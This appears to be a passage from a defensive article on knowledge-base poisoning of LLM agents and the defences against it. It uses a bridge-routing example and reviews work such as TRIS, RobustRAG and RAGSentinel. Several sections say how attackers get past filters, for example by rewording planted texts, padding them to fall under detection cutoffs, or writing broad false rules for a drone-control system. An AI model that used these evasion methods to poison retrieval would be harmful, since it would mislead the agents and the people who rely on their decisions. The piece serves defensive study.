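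The tests also differ in how much true information the model sees alongside the poison. In PoisonedRAG's main test, the planted texts could fill all five places in the search results, which left no room for a correct document. In a small test of three models, with about ten trials each, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added a second tool that searched the actual code and showed that the supposed safeguard did not exist. The share of trials in which the models simply accepted the false entries fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%.

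High laboratory success rates are therefore most relevant to subjects that few people write about. If a bridge in the middle of a city were closed, many drivers and local news sites would report it, so a false reopening notice would appear alongside plenty of accurate reports. A quiet rural bridge might be mentioned only in a four-year-old map record. A single false notice could then be the only recent information about it, and days might pass before anyone drove there and found it closed.

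## Which defences against poisoning hold up?

A company can try to stop poisoned records at five points: when someone writes them, when the company copies them, when a search returns them, when the agent combines them with other evidence, and when the agent acts. Researchers have studied some of these points much more than others. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. Of the attacks, 42 start by planting something in the knowledge base, but only 4 of the defences protect the knowledge base itself. Another 12 act on the search, 21 on what the model does with the results, and 19 protect confidential data.

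Filters that look for poisoned text have mostly worked well against the attacks their designers expected, but much worse when the wording changed. Voting among sources has a mathematical guarantee, but it needs several good sources on the same fact. Delaying or limiting the agent's actions can work even if nobody recognises the poison, though it makes the agent slower or more expensive to run.

### Restricting who can write

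Poisoning requires write access, so a company can start by restricting who can change its own records. For example, read-only accounts for agents that only look things up would have stopped ordinary users from changing the code graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked. But *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can also poison a knowledge base through an untrustworthy operator, a supplier, or a compromised system that feeds data into it.

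A company that copies a public map can decide which edits enter its copy, even though it can't decide who edits the original. OpenStreetMap's own limit on new accounts doesn't stop someone from making one false edit.

### Holding edits back

Mapbox checks changes to OpenStreetMap before its customers see them. Its *A Look at OpenStreetMap* describes quarantining any suspicious change until someone verifies it. The 2018 State of the Map talk *Can we validate every change on OSM* reported that Mapbox's team reviewed 80,000 changes a day, flagged 1,000 to 2,000 of them and fixed more than 200 defects. The OpenStreetMap community fixed half the problems. A company could therefore avoid some of this work by waiting and then copying only the edits that volunteers had not reverted.

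Suppose that mappers revert bad edits after 12 hours on average, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of someone reverting a bad edit in the next hour is the same however long it has been on the map. A hold of h hours then removes this share of bad edits:

1 − e^(−h/12)

For a 24-hour hold, this is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. A second day would remove only another 12 percentage points.

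Real delays vary more than this, as the repair times from the Pokémon GO study show.

| Length of hold | Bad edits removed, exponential example | Bad edits removed, Pokémon GO data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | 12% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 65% |
| 1 week | Over 99.9% | 83.5% |

Even the lower figures are optimistic, because that study missed any damage that nobody had repaired.

The company must also check what happened to each edit during the hold, since a delay alone removes nothing.

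A hold on edits works better if reverts are exempt. In the 12-hour example, a 24-hour hold cuts the average time the company uses each bad edit from 12 hours to 1.6 if it applies later reverts at once, but only to almost five hours if it holds them for a day too. An attacker could exploit this exemption by removing a genuine closure tag and calling the edit a revert. The company should treat that edit as a reopening of the bridge, whatever its label.

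### Freshness against safety

The same 24-hour hold also delays every true change by a day. If the county closes a bridge this morning, the delivery agent will keep sending vans there until tomorrow. Facebook's *MaRS*, which describes how the company maintains its own copy of OpenStreetMap, states that fresher data leaves less time to find errors. Facebook put correctness first and let its copy fall some days behind.

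A company can instead choose a different hold for each kind of record. Suppose that a share p of edits is false, that using a false edit costs B an hour, and that delaying a true one costs D an hour. If the company applies reverts at once, extending the hold is worthwhile while:

p × B × e^(−h/12) > (1 − p) × D

The best hold is therefore:

h = 12 × ln(pB / ((1 − p)D))

If pB is no greater than (1 − p)D, the company should not hold the edit at all. The table assumes that 1% of edits are false and that one vehicle an hour needs the bridge. As before, an unnecessary detour costs $30, and going to a closed bridge costs $100 for a van and $10,000 for a heavy lorry. The costs for the city name are invented.

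| Edit | Cost per hour of using a false edit | Cost per hour of delaying a true edit | Best hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed, for vans | $30 | $100 | None |
| Bridge reopened, for vans | $100 | $30 | None |
| Bridge reopened, for heavy lorries | $10,000 | $30 | 15 hours |
| New name for a city | $1,000 | $0.01 | 3.5 days |

The agent should act on reports of closures at once, because a false one causes only a detour. After a report that the bridge has reopened, it could send vans immediately but keep lorries away until the hold ends.

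These figures depend on mappers noticing bad edits. If they take 30 days on average to revert an error on a quiet rural road, a 24-hour hold removes only 3% of such errors, and an attacker can choose a quiet road. In a company's private files, a hold does nothing unless someone checks the new documents before it ends.

### Reviewing what the delay doesn't catch

Facebook found that waiting a couple of weeks was not enough, because some bad edits survived and the backlog kept growing. Its solution first compares the live map with the company's copy, so edits made and undone in the meantime never appear. Software then divides the differences into groups that reviewers can accept or reject separately without breaking the shape of a road, so one doubtful edit no longer delays the rest of the map.

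Facebook's automatic checks of OpenStreetMap data look for problems such as profanity and large changes of shape, and compare new roads with satellite images. In 2019, they approved about 1.6 billion of 1.8 billion changed features, leaving the rest for people to review. Facebook later published a checked version of the map called Daylight. *Map Validation at Facebook* (Yunzhi, 2021) explains that the company's team deleted bad data from Daylight or corrected it in OpenStreetMap.

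Facebook checks features less strictly if nobody has changed them for more than a year. This is reasonable in a busy city, where someone would probably have noticed an error by then, but a false record on a quiet road could pass more easily because nobody had noticed it. Facebook didn't report how much bad data got through.

Human review can also fail, as it did with the defaced name of New York. A rule that automatically dropped reverted edits would have blocked that edit. After the incident, Gundersen wrote that Mapbox had locked its whole map update pipeline while it audited its checks. The lock kept out all genuine corrections as well as new vandalism.

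### Can filters recognise poisoned text?

Some poison will get past any hold, so researchers have built filters that examine the documents a search returns. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three:

1. A different embedding model from the one used in the search sorts the retrieved documents into three clusters, and the filter keeps the largest.
2. A program compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each document and discards documents that largely repeat it.
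3. A language model answers the question from its own knowledge and discards documents that strongly contradict its answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

The main test of TRIS used PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved documents. On three sets of questions, the first two filters cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. On the first set, the system under attack answered 74% of questions correctly with these filters and 33% without them, compared with 76% when there was no attack. The two filters added about 12 milliseconds per question.

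Most of the protection came from the second filter, which by itself cut the attack's success rate on the first set from 67% to 4%. It worked because the planted texts began by repeating the question. An attacker who knows this can reword the question. On average, 4.97 of the five reworded texts still appeared among the 50 results, and the second filter caught almost none of them.

| Attack on the first set of questions | No defence | First two filters | All three filters |
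|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text repeats the question | 67% | 3% | 9% |
| Attacker rewords the question | 45% | 32% | 15% |
| Attacker tunes the text to the search program | About 74% | 53% | 28% |

The third filter helps against reworded texts but adds 16 to 19 seconds per question. It also depends on information the model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, it abstained and kept every document, so it would not help with a recent change such as a bridge closing last night. Its exception for genuine updates could also let through KEPo, the attack that disguises a falsehood as a later development.

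Bin Munir and colleagues did not test TRIS against attackers who know which models and settings it uses. They had also claimed that TRIS beats an earlier filter, TrustRAG, against attackers who adapt, but they withdrew that claim after a fairer comparison showed no clear difference.

Many other filters have the same weakness. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted texts that contained the question word for word, and five used poison with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from PoisonedRAG's texts and changed nothing else, the search still found 93% of them. But RAGuard, a filter that checks for odd wording and unusual similarity to the question, missed 76% of the poison, up from 19%.

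Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how often the filter rejected genuine documents at the setting used. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, TrustRAG's first stage rejected 24% of genuine documents, and a filter that looks for contradictions rejected 42%. If a rural bridge has only one genuine closure notice, rejecting that notice could be as harmful as accepting a fake one.

A filter can also fail because of where its cutoff is set. Kumar and Sahaym built a detector that caught all the poison in a medical test. After they padded the planted texts with shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones, it missed 99%. It still usually scored poison as more suspicious than genuine text, but almost all the poison's scores had fallen below the cutoff. A cutoff that rejected 5% of genuine documents would have reduced the misses to 32%. An attacker who targeted this detector got 98% of the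 poisoned documents past it.

### Protecting a small set of rules

Filtering is easier when the knowledge base is small and orderly. Solanki and colleagues simulated a military system in which a language model directs six drones, ground vehicles and robots guarding a set of gates. For each order, the system retrieves the three most relevant of 60 rules. The rules are divided equally among workflow, when to engage a target, and what the machines can do.

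The attacker doesn't need to know the orders in advance. Each false rule mentions drones, vehicles, gates, checkpoints and security, so it resembles almost any order. One false rule, which tells every machine to report to the north gate, was among the three results for 17 of 20 orders. When the order was to secure all the gates, it ranked above the genuine rule to keep at least one machine at each gate.

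The defence, CLD-KB, runs two checks on each retrieved rule. The first learns the region where the embeddings of genuine rules lie and flags anything outside it. The second measures the distance from the rule to its nearest neighbour in each of the three categories, then subtracts the smallest distance from the largest. Genuine rules are close to their own category and far from the others, so they scored above 0.20. The false rules mixed vocabulary from all three categories and scored below 0.15, under the filter's cutoff of 0.17.

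If either check flags a rule, CLD-KB permanently deletes it and moves on to the next result. In the tests, it caught all 24 false rules, deleted no genuine ones and added 7 milliseconds. No false rule reached the model, even when a quarter of the knowledge base was false.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the genuine rules in the test were the same ones the filter had learned from, and the researchers set the cutoff after seeing the gap between genuine and false rules. The attacker also didn't adapt to the defence, for example by writing a false rule in the style of a single category. CLD-KB would also permanently delete any new genuine rule that it wrongly flagged.

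The system also has a second language model that checks each decision against a verified copy of the rules. A simple program could reject any rule missing from that copy, without relying on embeddings. This would be a strong defence for 60 rules that rarely change, if attackers can't edit the verified copy. It would not work for a map that receives millions of changes a day.

### Answering from each passage separately

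Instead of trying to identify the poison, an agent can limit how much any one passage affects the answer. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, does this in four steps:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups, or treats each one separately.
2. A language model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others.
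3. Software extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough.
4. The model writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

A simple vote shows why this works. Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages about a bridge. Seven correctly report that it is closed, and three don't mention its status. If an attacker replaces three of the seven with claims that the bridge is open, "closed" still wins by four votes to three, however persuasive the planted passages are. Replacing a fourth would change the result to "open".

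With s supporting passages, the vote survives the replacement of m of them if:

s − m > m

The defence works only if the attacker replaces fewer than half of the passages that support the true answer. Adding irrelevant passages doesn't help. If only two passages support the true answer, replacing one produces a tie.

Xiang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for RobustRAG that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38%, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a limited number of malicious passages contained. The tests mostly allowed one malicious passage out of ten. Across the attacks tried, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

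The guarantee fails when the attacker plants more of the retrieved passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested a defence adapted from RobustRAG on a system that retrieves five passages. With one planted passage, the model endorsed the attacker's answer to 38% of the questions in one set and 23% in another. With five planted passages, the figures were 71% and 57%.

Answering from each passage separately also makes it harder to combine facts. If one passage says that Mill Bridge is closed and another says that Route 9 crosses Mill Bridge, a model needs both to conclude that Route 9 is blocked. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGSentinel* that RobustRAG reduced accuracy on questions that require this kind of reasoning by 16 to 21 percentage points, even without an attack.

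### Removing passages that disagree with the majority

RAGSentinel tries to remove poisoned passages and let the model read the rest together. A separate model reads the question alone, then with each passage in turn. RAGSentinel measures a passage's effect as the change in this model's internal state, recorded as a list of numbers. It then subtracts the passages' average effect, which mostly reflects their shared topic.

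RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median of the remaining passages, the point with the smallest total distance to them. A few extreme passages can't move this point as far as they could move an average. It scores each passage by how much its direction differs from those of the median and the passage's nearest neighbours, and passes at most the best-scoring half to the language model.

The researchers tested three attacks on three language models and three sets of questions, with one planted passage among ten. The attacks succeeded 24% to 65% of the time without a defence, and at most 11% of the time with RAGSentinel. RAGSentinel increased the time per question from half a second to about one second, but was still roughly three times as fast as RobustRAG. With Llama 3.1, it also lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points when there was no attack.

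Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RAGSentinel works and chose passages to get past particular steps. In the example they give, this raised the attack success rate from 8% to 11%. But these attackers couldn't test their passages on the separate model. An attacker who guessed which model it was could, because it can be a public model.

RAGSentinel kept the attack success rate below 14% with two planted passages. With about four, wrong answers began to outnumber right ones, even though most passages were still genuine. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if poisoned and genuine passages have clearly different effects on the separate model, which a defender can't confirm for a new attack.

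Majority methods can also reject true updates. Suppose nine old pages describe a bridge as open and the county has just published a notice that it is closed. A vote would choose "open", and RAGSentinel might remove the notice as an outlier. Xiang and colleagues ignore dates because attackers can fake them. Their guarantee protects an answer that most of the relevant passages support, so it offers little protection for a fact that has just changed. An agent could remove stale records before voting, but it would need dates from a source that the attacker can't edit.

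### Defences can introduce errors

A defence can prevent some wrong answers while causing others. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. On 100 questions with one planted passage each, TrustRAG appeared to remove the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduce it into 20 others. Those counts came from a simple search for the attacker's words. The researchers then read these responses and found that 16 of the 20 removals were real improvements. In 14 of the 20 additions, the model mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it, which left six new errors. TrustRAG therefore improved more answers than it made worse, although the search had shown no net change.

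Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim, from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another.

Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual search scores. It stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none that used five. Once most of the results were poisoned, there were few genuine ones to compare them with.

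### Limiting what the agent can do

Some poison will get through, but a company can also limit the damage a false record causes. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM agents security duality* that a small compromise can grow into a larger failure as an agent uses tools over many steps. If a false record lists a closed bridge as reopened, an agent might reroute a lorry, cancel its backup and give the customer a delivery time before anyone notices the mistake.

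The right level of caution depends on the possible harm, just as it does when an agent decides whether to pay for a check. Kumar and Sahaym describe a rule for this. If accepting a poisoned document costs ρ times as much as rejecting a genuine one, the agent should reject a document when the chance that it is poisoned exceeds:

1 / (1 + ρ)

With the costs used above, the agent should ignore a reopening notice for vans if the chance that it is false exceeds 23%. For heavy lorries, the limit is 0.3%. None of the surveyed defences adjusts its cutoff to the possible harm. But the rule needs a reliable estimate of the chance of poisoning, and the tests of filters suggest that an agent often won't have one.

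Confirming a claim with an independent source makes poisoning less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker can get a false reopening notice past the agent's filters 15% of the time, and a phone call to the county wrongly confirms it 2% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the attack succeeds 0.3% of the time. If the agent instead checks the notice against another copy of the same database, the attack still succeeds 15% of the time. The agent must also get the phone number from somewhere other than the notice.

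The most direct evidence comes from a small test by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues. Models that could check false entries against the actual code were much less likely to accept them, but the test covered only the models' answers, not their actions. Solanki and colleagues describe a final check before the machines receive their orders, but they measured whether false rules reached the model, not whether the check stopped harmful orders.

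Confirmation by a person works only if the person checks the information. The Mapbox reviewer approved an edit that software had flagged, and US commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old target data. A company can make it harder to skip that check by having the software block an irreversible action until someone enters new evidence, such as the name of the engineer who confirmed that a bridge was safe.

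The company can also limit how many vehicles rely on one unconfirmed record. If 50 vans are due to cross a bridge after a reopening notice, the agent could send one first and wait for the driver's report. A false notice would then cost $100 instead of $5,000. A test trip wouldn't be acceptable for a heavy lorry on a weakened bridge, where even the first crossing could be disastrous.

If an agent cautiously believes every road closure report, attackers can easily delay the vans with false ones instead. A false closure that sends 50 vans on a detour would cost the company $1,500, so the company should have someone check closures too, while the vans take the longer route.
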